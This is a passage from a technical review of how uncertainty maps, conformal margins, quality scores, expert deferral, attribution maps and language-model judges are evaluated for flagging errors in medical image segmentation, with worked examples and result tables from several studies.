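AvU = (n_AC + n_IU) / (n_AC + n_AU + n_IC + n_IU) = (9,000 + 300) / 10,000 = 0.93

AvU is high here, at 0.93, despite a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 60%, mainly because 9,000 of the 10,000 voxels were both accurate and certain. A blank map, which flags nothing, would score higher, at 9,500 / 10,000 = 0.95. AvU is therefore a poor way to choose between maps unless precision and recall are reported with it.

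Voxel-by-voxel counts can also be too strict. A flag one voxel away from an error counts as a false alarm, and the error counts as missed, although a reviewer would probably notice the error. *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) proposes blurring both the uncertainty map and the error map before comparing them, which reduces the penalty for near misses.

### Training a network with the AvU measure

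Mody and colleagues used AvU to train a Bayesian U-Net to be uncertain only where it was wrong. They added a second loss, −ln(AvU), to the usual segmentation loss. The second loss is zero for a perfect map and 0.07 for the example above. Training needs a loss that changes smoothly, but the four counts jump whenever a voxel crosses the threshold, so they replaced the counts with smooth weighted sums. They also averaged the loss over many thresholds.

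The study compared eleven models, including an ordinary network, an ensemble of five, test-time augmentation and five methods designed to improve calibration. The models were trained on 33 head and neck CT scans and, separately, on 66 prostate MRI scans, then tested on scans from the same trial or clinic (18 CT, 34 MRI) and on 50 scans from elsewhere. The training CTs came from American patients and the outside CTs from Chinese patients. Many of the outside MRI scans involved a coil in the rectum, and some came from older machines. Thin deviations, of the size on which experts commonly disagree, counted as correct.

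Five of the models had these areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | CT, same trial | CT, elsewhere | MRI, same clinic | MRI, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.280 | 0.221 |
| Label smoothing | 0.175 | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.191 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.257 | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.284 |
| Bayesian network | 0.221 | 0.277 | 0.291 | 0.257 |
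| Bayesian network with AvU loss | 0.251 | 0.301 | 0.305 | 0.262 |

The AvU loss improved the Bayesian network on all four tests without significantly lowering Dice. The Bayesian network trained with it beat the ensemble on two tests and did worse on the other two, with about a third as many parameters. The loss did not help the ordinary network, perhaps because it needs a model that already produces some uncertainty. The gains are small, and an area of 0.30 still means low precision over much of the curve.

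Label smoothing, one of the five calibration methods, softens the training labels so that the network never learns to be completely certain. On both CT tests, it was the best calibrated of the eleven models, with the lowest ECE, but the worst at pointing to errors, with the lowest area under the precision-recall curve. Mody and colleagues suggest that this is because methods that make a network less confident in general also make it uncertain along boundaries that it drew correctly.

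Other forms of calibration training may work better. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) adds a calibration error to the training loss and shows less extreme probabilities in wrongly labelled regions, particularly those the model missed. That observation comes from looking at example maps, so it is weaker evidence than Mody's measurements.

### Errors away from the contour

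A reviewer who follows the contour will see most small boundary errors without help, but can more easily overlook a missed lesion or a false one far from the real structure. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) measured errors away from the contour separately, using photographs of skin lesions and ultrasound images of the breast. Flagging the 10% of pixels with the highest entropy in each image caught only 21% of these errors in the skin images and 15% in the ultrasound images.

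Disagreement between five networks did slightly better, at 27% and 20%. A separate network trained to predict errors did much better, at 53% and 43%. It was trained on mistakes that segmentation networks had made on images outside their own training data, and it used the whole image rather than only the uncertainty around the contour. It still missed about half of the distant errors at that budget.

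*Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) found raised uncertainty throughout both missed and falsely detected lesions, but mainly at the edges of correctly segmented ones. Uncertainty was still significantly better at identifying false detections than missed lesions.

The lymph node study shows the same imbalance in radiotherapy. Brioso and colleagues used a single network's entropy map to flag the most uncertain 0.5% of each scan. The flagged regions covered 89% of the voxels the network had wrongly added and 69% of those it had missed. Flagging 5% covered all of the wrongly added voxels but only 73% of the missed ones. With temperature scaling, flagging 5% covered 98% of the missed voxels.

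This last result is surprising because scaling should not change the order of the voxels. Ties probably explain it. The unscaled network was so confident that many voxels had practically zero entropy, and the researchers had to choose among tied voxels at random. Scaling would have separated those values. A larger budget also reduces precision. The Dice overlap between flags and errors fell from 0.37 at a budget of 0.5% to 0.06 at 5%, so most of the additional flags were on correct voxels.

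### Margins with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to draw a margin that should contain the reference structure with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) presents a version that needs only the finished masks, so it could work with a commercial tool that doesn't expose its probabilities.

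Suppose a hospital has 99 scans with reference contours that the model has never seen. For each scan, the software expands the predicted mask until it covers the reference, and records the margin this took. It then sorts the 99 margins from smallest to largest and, for 90% coverage, takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that margin is 6 mm, the software draws a second outline 6 mm outside each new predicted contour. This outline has at least a 90% chance of containing the whole reference structure.

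*Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the same idea inwards, shrinking the mask until, with a chosen probability, the remaining false positives cover no more than a set share of the original mask, such as 5%. A display could show both outlines, with the doubtful tissue between them.

High coverage can require marking a large area as ambiguous. On artificial test images, *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) marked 0.2% of voxels as ambiguous for 80% coverage, 3.1% for 90% and 16.8% for 95%. The last figure varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

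A fixed margin of this kind has the same width around the whole structure and for every patient. It indicates how far off the model tends to be, but not which part of the current contour is wrong. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) lists uniform expansion among the weaknesses of earlier methods. The margin also starts from a contour, so a lesion that the model missed completely gets no margin. Paul and colleagues describe a related limit in a PET/CT study. The conformal threshold could bound the share of tumour voxels missed but not the chance of missing a lesion, because no threshold can recover a lesion that doesn't appear in the network's output at all.

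The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, which in practice means that the new scan comes from the same population as the calibration scans. A new scanner or a change in the mix of patients can break this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled a test set to change only how common each class was, and coverage fell below the guaranteed level. That experiment used labels for whole images, but the guarantee for segmentation depends on the same assumption.

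Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across patients. With 90% coverage, the margin could fail for every patient with a horseshoe kidney, as long as it fails for no more than a tenth of patients overall.

A low average miss rate can also hide a higher rate in part of the image, as Paul and colleagues found when they applied conformal risk control to their error-predicting network. This method sets the flagging threshold so that the expected share of missed errors stays below a target, in their case 20%. With one threshold for the whole image, the flags missed about 18% of all errors, but 32% of the errors far from the contour in the skin images and 36% in the ultrasound images. Separate thresholds near the contour and far from it cut these figures to 19% and 21%, but increased the average flagged area from 9.8% to 11.4% of the skin images and from 15.1% to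 20.0% of the ultrasound images. In at least one in ten ultrasound images, the reviewer would have had to check more than a third of the image.

### New scanners, hospitals and rare anatomy

An uncertainty map is most valuable on scans unlike the training data, where the model makes more mistakes. If uncertainty doesn't rise with the errors, the model can make an error with high confidence, which is called a silent failure. Shet and colleagues used degraded brain scans to show how easily this happens with a single network. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) lists common clinical causes, including noise from low-field scanners, patient movement and inconsistent use of contrast agent.

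Mody and colleagues' network with the AvU loss was worse at ranking errors on scans from elsewhere. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.66 on CT and from 0.96 to 0.91 on prostate MRI. The area under the precision-recall curve rose on the outside CT scans, but probably because more voxels were wrong there, which makes a flag more likely to hit an error by chance.

Even mild image degradation can reduce both segmentation accuracy and the uncertainty map's ability to identify errors. When Maganti added slight noise and blur to retinal photographs, Dice fell from 0.764 to 0.517 and the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.765 to 0.648. Severe degradation reduced Dice to 0.186 but left the AUROC at 0.655. The map still identified errors better than chance under severe degradation, but so many pixels were wrong that sending the most uncertain ones to a person removed few of the errors. Maganti recommends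 that users monitor average uncertainty after deployment and keep checking the map against a small set of labelled images.

In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, segmenting organs, bones and muscles on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from outside their training collection. They tested whether uncertainty inside a predicted structure could identify structures with a Dice below 0.7. Disagreement between five versions of their 3D network worked well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on CT and 0.92 on MRI. The entropy of one 3D network scored only 0.73 and 0.60. Ranking structures by predicted volume, smallest first, scored 0.80 and 0.85, so on these scans a reviewer would have done better to check the smallest structures first than to rely on this entropy. Entropy was more useful in a network that processed five slices at a time, where it scored 0.83 on both CT and MRI.

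These AUROC values leave out the worst failures, the 88 structures that the 3D network missed entirely. Because the network predicted nothing there, Hémon and colleagues had no uncertainty to measure. Checking the output against a list of expected structures would catch a missing kidney, but not a missing tumour that nobody expected. Some of the counted failures may also be harmless. The reference masks seem to include unedited output from another segmentation tool, so the network may have scored lower for following a different convention.

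Disagreement between models should be more informative when they have less in common. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues combined hippocampus segmentation tools that different groups had built with different methods and trained on different patients. Disagreement among three of these tools flagged gross failures in two dementia datasets and one epilepsy dataset, and in a separate set of scans it rose with the severity of motion artefacts. The epilepsy dataset had only eight patients, too few to estimate how often such a system would miss a failure.

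Conformal thresholds also need checking at each hospital. Paul and colleagues set thresholds on one collection of skin images and applied them unchanged to another. The flags missed 21% of errors near the contour and 26% of those farther away, against a target of 20%. Resetting the thresholds on 100 images from the new collection brought both averages below the target. Paul and colleagues also cite a study of organs on CT in which guarantees set at one hospital failed for most organs at another. A hospital that wants a valid guarantee therefore needs its own reference contours, and probably new ones when it changes scanner or protocol.

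Recalibration is less likely to help with rare anatomy, because 100 local scans may not include a single horseshoe kidney. Software could instead flag any unusual-looking scan, but Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, argues that an unusual scan is not necessarily one the model gets wrong. A system that flagged scans only for being unusual would interrupt clinicians over odd but easy cases and miss confident errors on familiar-looking scans. Zhu proposes a pilot experiment to test whether a model can identify which of its errors a clinician's input could repair.

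## Scoring a whole segmentation and deciding who reviews it

An uncertainty map helps a reviewer who has already opened a scan. A department with dozens of scans to check also needs to know which ones need the most time. Software can sort the segmentations by quality score or flag those below a threshold. For sorting, the score only has to rank bad segmentations below good ones. A score displayed as a predicted Dice also has to be close to the true Dice.

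### Averaging an uncertainty map

The simplest score is the average uncertainty over all voxels. It depends partly on the size of the structure, because voxels along the contour are uncertain even when the contour is correct, and a large organ has more of them. Suppose a scan has a million voxels, with an entropy of 0.9 bits at each boundary voxel and zero elsewhere. A well-drawn liver with 40,000 boundary voxels has an average of 0.036 bits. A small tumour with 2,000 boundary voxels has an average of 0.0018 bits, even if its contour is in the wrong place.

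Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024), in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, studied tumours of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, in 67 patients. Lower entropy over the whole image went with slightly worse segmentations (the correlation between certainty and Dice was −0.26). When they averaged entropy only over voxels inside the predicted tumour, the correlation was 0.70. Large tumours have long edges but are often easier to segment, which may explain the negative correlation.

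Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested several ways to correct for size. One ignores a band four voxels wide along the contour. Another averages confidence within small cubes and uses the lowest average as the score. A third trains a regression forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict Dice from five features: the average confidence inside the structure, outside it and along its edge, the structure's size, and the number of separate pieces in the mask. The first two improved results slightly at best. The forest helped on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate dataset, which had very few training scans.

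### Comparing several masks

A score can also measure how well several masks of the same scan agree. The masks may come from an ensemble or from repeated runs with dropout. The software calculates Dice for every pair and takes the average:

Pairwise Dice = [2 / (M(M − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} Dice(A_i, A_j)

Here M is the number of masks. If three networks produce masks whose overlaps are 0.90, 0.84 and 0.81, the score is 0.85. A long edge raises average entropy but does not lower this score in the same way. Small structures tend to get lower scores, but their true Dice also tends to be lower.

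The number of pairs rises quickly with the number of predictions. Sahlsten's team ran each of five networks 60 times with dropout, which would have meant 44,850 pairs per patient. They left out pairwise Dice because of the computation required and used the coefficient of variation of the tumour volume, which is the standard deviation of the predicted volumes divided by their mean. For predicted volumes of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm³, it is 0.14. The coefficient is quick to compute but doesn't measure differences in position. If two networks each predicted a 10 cm³ tumour, but on opposite sides of the throat, it would be zero.

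A hospital with only one finished tool and no access to its internals could still compare the tool's mask with a second model's. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) does this for bowel polyps, calling the second model a referee and counting a true Dice below 0.50 as a failure.

### Reverse classification accuracy

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (Valindria et al., 2017) proposed a score that needs only one mask, plus a collection of reference scans with trusted contours. The software builds a new segmentation method using the new scan and its predicted mask as the only training example. It then runs this method on the reference scans and measures Dice against their trusted contours. The highest Dice becomes the score.

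Suppose the new method scores 0.35, 0.47, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.88 on five reference scans. The predicted quality is the highest score, 0.88. This makes more sense than the average because a method built from one patient can only be expected to work on patients with similar anatomy. A bad mask should produce a method that does badly on all five scans.

The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes three versions of the new method that Valindria's team built. One uses a type of random forest, another a small neural network, and the third label propagation, which aligns the new scan with a reference scan and carries the mask across. The forest and label propagation versions predicted Dice accurately for several segmentation methods, but the software has to repeat the procedure for every new mask. It could also give a low score to a good contour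 of a horseshoe kidney if no reference patient has such a kidney. This false alarm would waste time but be less dangerous than missing a bad contour.

### Networks trained to predict Dice

Another approach is to train a second network on scans, masks and each mask's true Dice, so that it can predict Dice for new masks without a reference. This network needs to learn from masks of widely varying quality, but a good segmentation network produces few bad ones. Developers can get more bad masks by damaging masks artificially or by saving the outputs of a partly trained network. The predictor may then learn to recognise artificial damage better than the mistakes of a finished network.

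In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), an AI coding agent trained Dice predictors on real predictions and artificially damaged masks, then used them to judge its own work over several rounds of revision. The rank correlation between predicted and true Dice was between 0.66 and 0.88 across all validation masks, but only 0.25 among revisions of the same case. The predictors barely helped the agent, which reached a mean Dice of 0.709 with them, 0.700 without them, and 0.798 when it could see the true Dice. A predictor like this might help a department choose which patient to review first, but it would be a poor guide to whether a clinician's latest edit had improved a contour.

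### SegAE, a vision-language judge

Most quality predictors cover a few organs. *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SegAE, which covers 142 structures on CT. SegAE takes a slice, a mask and the structure's name, and predicts the mask's Dice score. The name matters because a mask that covers parts of two neighbouring vertebrae could be a poor attempt at either one. In tests without the other refinements, adding the name raised the correlation between predicted and true Dice from 0.797 to 0.853.

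Training combines two losses. One is the squared difference between the predicted Dice ĥ and the true Dice h. Used alone, it pulls predictions towards the most common scores, so a second loss compares pairs of masks of the same or similar structures:

Ranking loss = max(0, (ĥᵢ − ĥⱼ)(hⱼ − hᵢ) + ξ)

Here ξ is a small positive margin. Suppose two masks have true Dice values of 0.90 and 0.60, and SegAE predicts 0.70 and 0.75. The product is (−0.05) × (−0.30) = 0.015, so the loss is positive and training pushes the two predictions towards the right order. If SegAE predicts 0.85 and 0.65, the product is −0.06, and the loss is zero if ξ is at most 0.06.

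To get masks of varying quality, Chen's team saved copies of a segmentation network at ten points during training, since earlier copies produced worse masks. This gave them over four million pairs of slice and mask, but from only 50 CT scans, a fifth of which they kept for testing. On these test scans, the full system's predictions had a correlation of 0.902 with true Dice. On a separate abdominal dataset whose masks the team had artificially shrunk or expanded, SegAE's correlation was 0.850 for shrunken masks and 0.775 for expanded ones. Neither test measures how well SegAE finds the mistakes that a finished contouring tool makes at another hospital.

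The paper claims that SegAE cuts quality-checking time by 70% per label. This appears to mean computing time, because SegAE took 0.06 seconds per three-dimensional mask, 70% less than the 0.20 seconds for an entropy score. Dropout took 0.42 seconds. The paper reports no clinician timings, and a clinician would not notice so small a saving. The paper also claims a one-third cut in annotation work, which applies to building training sets. A network trained after manual correction of the 20 cases SegAE ranked worst did as well as one trained after correction of 30 random cases.

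SegAE may be more useful for cleaning large datasets, as Chen's team intended. It predicted a Dice below 0.8 for 12.6% of the masks they examined in AbdomenAtlas, a collection of more than 5,000 scans with contours partly drawn by AI. In a clinic, a predicted Dice would have the same limitations as Dice itself, including its weak relation to editing time. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that the same design could learn to predict a different measure with suitable training data. Added path length would be an obvious candidate.

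### Risk and coverage

A department can turn a score into a decision rule by setting a threshold, flagging the segmentations that score below it and releasing the rest. Coverage is the share of cases released, and selective risk is the average risk among them. If the department counts each segmentation as either acceptable or a failure, selective risk is the share of released cases that are failures.

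Suppose software scores 100 segmentations, of which 10 are failures. It flags the 20 with the lowest scores, which include 8 of the failures. The other 80 include the remaining 2, so the selective risk at 80% coverage is 2 / 80 = 2.5%. The risk would be 10% without flagging, and the expected risk would also be 10% if the software flagged 20 cases at random.

A risk-coverage curve plots this pair of numbers for every possible threshold. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk but requires more reviews, and the benefit of each extra review can shrink quickly. If the software flagged 40 cases and caught 9 failures, the risk would fall to 1 / 60 = 1.7%, but the extra 20 reviews would have found only one more failure. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the quality of the segmentations as well as on how well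 the score ranks cases.

In radiotherapy, a professional still has to approve every contour, so a "released" case would get an ordinary check and a flagged case a longer one. The 2.5% is then the share of contours getting the ordinary check that are failures. It does not measure how many of those failures the reviewer would catch.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In the example, 12 of the 20 flagged cases are fine. A quality network for fetal brain scans that Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues cite did only slightly better, catching 74% of failures with a precision of 55%. They note that whether such a system saves time depends on how long it takes to review and correct a flagged segmentation compared with drawing it from scratch.

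### Which scores catch failures

Zenk's team used the area under the risk-coverage curve to compare these approaches in a benchmark that the journal *Medical Image Analysis* published in 2025. They measured risk as 1 − Dice, which avoids choosing a cut-off for failure. The main tests used five public collections of three-dimensional scans, most of which included test cases unlike the training data:

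| Task | Training scans | Test scans | What differs in the test scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 450 | Scanners from other manufacturers |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 92 | Other institutions |
| Covid-19 lung lesions, CT | 160 | 109 | Other institutions |
| Kidney and kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | No deliberate difference |

A sixth, smaller task used two-dimensional brain images with artificial faults. The methods included average entropy, pairwise Dice, a network trained to predict Dice, and two detectors of unusual cases. One detector measured the distance between the segmentation network's internal features for a scan and those for its training scans. The other learned what correct masks look like and gave unusually shaped masks a low score.

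Pairwise Dice between five separately trained networks was the best method overall. Pairwise Dice between dropout runs of one network came a close second, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't train five. Zenk and colleagues found that the network trained to predict Dice often came third but did much worse on the prostate and Covid-19 scans, perhaps because of the small prostate training set and the change of institution. The average entropy of a single network was clearly better than random ordering only on the heart and prostate. On the kidney and Covid-19 tasks, the average Dice of released cases, averaged over all thresholds, was more than 0.1 higher with the five-network method than with average entropy, partly because the ensemble produced better masks.

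The detector based on internal features was better than any other method on most datasets at recognising scans from a different source, but it was not among the best at catching failures, as we would expect from Zhu's argument about unusual scans.

The winning method also had silent failures. In one kidney scan, the networks agreed in labelling masses outside the kidneys and a nonexistent extra kidney, so pairwise Dice was high. In a Covid-19 example, the score was far from the true Dice. Such a score can still sort cases correctly, but a display should not present it to clinicians as the expected Dice.

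### A threshold for throat tumours

A clinic needs one threshold that it can apply to each new patient. Sahlsten's team based theirs on a Dice of 0.61, the average agreement between experts who outline these tumours on PET/CT. They fitted a straight line relating uncertainty to Dice in 224 patients from a public dataset, then found the uncertainty that corresponded to 0.61. For an ensemble of five networks, this was a coefficient of variation of 0.20. The five volumes in the earlier example, with a coefficient of 0.14, would pass. Volumes of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 cm³ have a coefficient of 0.28, so the system would flag that patient.

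They tested the threshold on 67 patients from another hospital and report that it correctly predicted whether the segmentation was good or poor in 86.6% of them. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dice below 0.61 | 4 | 8 |
| Dice of 0.61 or above | 1 | 54 |

The threshold therefore missed 8 of the 12 poor segmentations. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 55 of the 67 patients (82.1%). At a coverage of 92.5%, the share of poor segmentations fell from 17.9% among all patients to 12.9% among those not flagged.

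Stricter thresholds caught more poor segmentations but released fewer. A threshold corresponding to a Dice of 0.85 released segmentations for 47 of the 67 patients, with an average Dice of 0.769, compared with 0.720 for all 67. A threshold corresponding to 0.90 released segmentations for two patients. In both cases, the released segmentations were worse than the threshold suggested, as is usual when scans come from a new hospital. The test was also easier than clinical use in one respect, because Sahlsten and colleagues had cropped every scan around the expert's tumour contour, so the networks never had to search the rest of the scan for the tumour.

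### Sending only part of an image to an expert

A case-level score doesn't show where to look. Paul and colleagues add that it doesn't show how much of an image a reviewer should see or how many errors would then be missed. One alternative is to defer regions to an expert, who labels only the parts of the image where the model is likely to do worse than she would.

*DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose between the model's label and the expert's for each pixel. The network scores both options and picks the one with the higher score. During training, the loss raises each score where the corresponding label matches the reference, and lowers the expert's score where the expert's label doesn't match. A second loss encourages the network to make the same choice for neighbouring pixels, because a clinician could hardly review thousands of scattered pixels.

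This differs from sending every uncertain pixel to an expert, who may also be unreliable where the image is ambiguous. Tian's team compared their method with one that replaces the most uncertain patches with an expert's labels. On photographs of the optic disc and cup in the eye, the patch method reached a Dice of 0.904. After fine-tuning, MedSAM, the general-purpose medical segmentation model they built on, reached 0.968 without an expert. The expert's labels may have been worse than the model's in those patches, but the abrupt patch borders may also have lowered the score.

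No clinician made corrections during the experiments. For some datasets, Tian's team simulated an expert by setting how often the labels matched the reference: 92% inside the structure and 98% both in the background and along the boundary. For others, they copied the chosen pixels from contours a clinician had drawn earlier.

| Structure | Expert labels | Dice, model alone | Dice, with one expert | Pixels deferred |
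|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MRI | Simulated | 0.862 | 0.971 | 4.3% |
| Liver tumour, CT | Simulated | 0.592 | 0.910 | 0.5% |
| Prostate, MRI (another dataset) | Clinician | 0.948 | 0.967 | 1.3% |
| Brain growth, MRI | Clinician | 0.832 | 0.867 | 1.3% |
| Kidney, CT | Clinician | 0.907 | 0.945 | 3.2% |
| Liver, CT | Clinician | 0.931 | 0.936 | 1.6% |
| Optic disc and cup, photographs | Clinician | 0.968 | 0.974 | 2.0% |

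The gains were much smaller with real clinicians' contours, partly because the model was already better on most of those datasets. A simulated expert who is right on 98% of boundary pixels is also probably too accurate, since real experts disagree most at the boundary. The kidney, CT liver and eye results may still be inflated, because the "expert" was one of the clinicians whose contours made up the reference. The results for brain growth and the second prostate dataset don't have this problem.

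Deferring even 0.5% of pixels can leave an expert with considerable work, because most of each image is background. If a tumour fills 1% of a slice, 0.5% of the slice is an area half the size of the tumour. The expert would also have to look at the surrounding anatomy before labelling the deferred pixels. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether the method saves time.

Adding experts did not always help either. With three clinicians instead of one, Dice rose from 0.867 to 0.893 for brain growth but fell from 0.967 to 0.957 for the prostate, even though the share of prostate pixels deferred rose from 1.3% to 7.9%.

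### Accept, query or defer

Both a case-level threshold and DeferredSeg select either the model's answer or a person's. Zhu proposes a third option, in which the system prompts the clinician for a small input, such as a click or a short correction, and uses it to update the mask. The system would accept the mask if the risk is low, request a small input if that is likely to repair the mask, and otherwise defer the case to full review.

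The choice depends on whether the error can be repaired, which is separate from how large it is. A liver mask that spills into the stomach may be badly wrong but need only one click to fix, while a tumour contour may be nearly right but impossible to settle with a click because experts disagree about where the edge is. Zhu calls a case correctable if the clinician can reach at least one acceptable mask, given the inputs she can provide in the time allowed and the changes the software can make in response. If she can't reach one, more clicks only waste her time.

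Even for a correctable case, a query has to be worth its cost:

Net value = cost of stopping now − expected cost of stopping after the answer − cost of asking

The loss from stopping is the expected harm from accepting the mask or the loss from a full review, including any errors that remain afterwards, whichever is lower. Suppose that, on a common scale, accepting the mask has a loss of 12 and a full review has a loss of 10, so stopping now has a loss of 10. If a click adds a loss of 1 and should reduce the loss from stopping to 4, its net value is 5 and the system requests it. If no click can produce an acceptable mask, the loss from stopping stays at 10, so a click has a net value of −1 and the system defers to a full review. Early in deployment, when nobody knows how clinicians will respond, Zhu would calculate the net value using the least helpful plausible answer and have the system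 ask only if that value is positive.

Software can't directly check whether it can reach an acceptable mask, because that would require the correct contour. It would have to estimate the chance from past or simulated interactions. If simulated clinicians give more helpful answers than real ones, the estimate will be too optimistic and the system will ask too often.

Zhu is the sole author of this proposal and reports no experiments. By the paper's criteria, the proposal would fail if its estimate of repairability did no better than chance at new hospitals or added nothing to an ordinary predicted quality score.

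## Producing explanations and written critiques of a segmentation

A low quality score indicates that a segmentation may be poor but doesn't show a clinician what is wrong with it. Developers have tried to provide this information with attribution maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of a scan influenced the model, and with language models that assess a segmentation in words.

### Attribution maps for many voxels

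Researchers first developed attribution maps for classifiers, which give one answer per image, such as "pneumonia". Erdur and colleagues divide the methods for making these maps into two families. Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure how much the answer changes. Backpropagation methods use gradients, which measure how quickly the answer would change if a pixel or a value inside the network changed slightly.

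A segmentation network gives a separate answer for every voxel, so a developer has to choose which answers to explain. Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, made a separate map for each voxel they studied. Doing this for a whole scan would produce millions of maps, so they picked points with an anatomical meaning, such as places where a blood vessel branches. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, instead combine all the voxels in a region M into one score, their average probability of having the target label:

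S = (1 / |M|) Σ_{v ∈ M} p_v

To make an occlusion map, the software covers one patch of the image with a uniform value, runs the network again and records how far S falls. If covering a patch lowers S from 0.80 to 0.60, the patch gets a value of 0.20. Each patch needs its own run, so a three-dimensional grid with 20 patches along each side would take 8,000 runs.

Gradient methods are much faster. Seg-Grad-CAM, a common one, uses the feature maps in a late layer of the network, each of which shows where the network detected a certain pattern. For each map, it averages the gradient of S over all locations and multiplies the map by that average, then adds the weighted maps together. Seg-XRes-CAM instead multiplies each location by its own gradient.

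Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place because it averages gradients across locations. Suppose a feature has a value of 4 at two locations, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.3. The average gradient is 0.1, so Seg-Grad-CAM gives both locations a score of 0.4. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives 2.0 and −1.2, which correctly shows that strengthening the feature at the second location would lower S. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) finds that Seg-Grad-CAM highlights misleading regions and proposes a location-by-location version for medical images.

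Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, look for the smallest part of the image that is enough for the network to produce its segmentation. They suggest that this region could also help judge whether the segmentation is reliable.

### Why influence says little about the boundary

Developers have mostly judged these maps by whether they look convincing. Sakib's team tested them by covering the 20% of pixels inside the target that a map rated most influential. If the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network used, S should fall sharply. They also covered the top-rated pixels outside the target, which should have little effect. On everyday photographs, occlusion maps did best on both tests, but they had an advantage because they are also made by covering pixels. Seg-XRes-CAM was faster and changed less when the image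 changed slightly.

Even a faithful map may not help a clinician judge a contour, because S includes only the voxels in M. If M is the predicted mask, the map shows why the network marked those voxels. When the network marks 80 voxels of a gland and misses 28, the map doesn't explain why it missed the 28, because they contribute nothing to S. A developer could calculate S over the missed voxels instead, but would first have to know where they are.

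The maps are also too coarse for checking an edge. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM heat maps with the true outlines of foot ulcers. The intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, was 0.011, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes such maps as coarse evidence that should not serve as outlines.

A separate map for each voxel is more precise, but what it shows is often obvious. Garret's team trained U-Nets to segment blood vessels in liver CT and brain MRI, then made more than 11,000 such maps. Nearly all of them showed one compact spot of strong influence. The median distance from the centre of the spot to the voxel being explained was 0.64 voxels on CT and 0.20 on MRI, so a clinician who wanted to know why a contour runs where it does would mostly see a bright spot on the contour. The strength of the influence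 had little relation to a vessel's thickness or its connections to other vessels, so the networks seemed to rely on local appearance more than on anatomy.

Garret and colleagues examined only voxels that the network had correctly labelled as vessel, so their results don't show whether mislabelled voxels produce different maps. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review of explanation methods, warns that a heat map may highlight the correct area even when the prediction is wrong, and that models with similar accuracy can produce very different maps. Attribution maps are probably more useful to developers, who can look for signs that a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a marker on the patient's skin.

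### The Hierarchical Clinical Reasoner

Language models can describe a fault directly. *Beyond Pixel Agreement* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Hierarchical Clinical Reasoner, a long prompt that leads a general-purpose language model through a four-stage assessment. The model receives one slice of a scan with the segmentation drawn on it, the name of the organ and the type of scan.

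It first describes how the organ should look on such a scan, including its brightness, texture and neighbours. Next it describes simple visual features of the contour: whether it forms a closed loop, whether the brightness changes at the contour, and whether the tissue inside looks uniform. It then compares these observations with the expected anatomy, looking for an implausible shape or position, missed parts of the target and spillage into other tissue. Finally it summarises the segmentation's strengths and weaknesses and gives a score from 1 to 5.

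Sheng's team tested the prompt on slices showing brain lesions, breast lesions, livers, lung nodules, lung tumours and prostates. nnU-Net had produced all 479 segmentations, and clinical experts had rated each one from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as "accept" and the rest as "reject". The language models had no training for the task. The team trained ordinary image classifiers on 383 slices for comparison, and tested both the classifiers and the language models on the other 96.

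The published percentages imply these counts for the language models:

| Language model | Accuracy | Poor segmentations accepted (of 38) | Good segmentations rejected (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 5 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.8% | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.5% | 1 | 36 |

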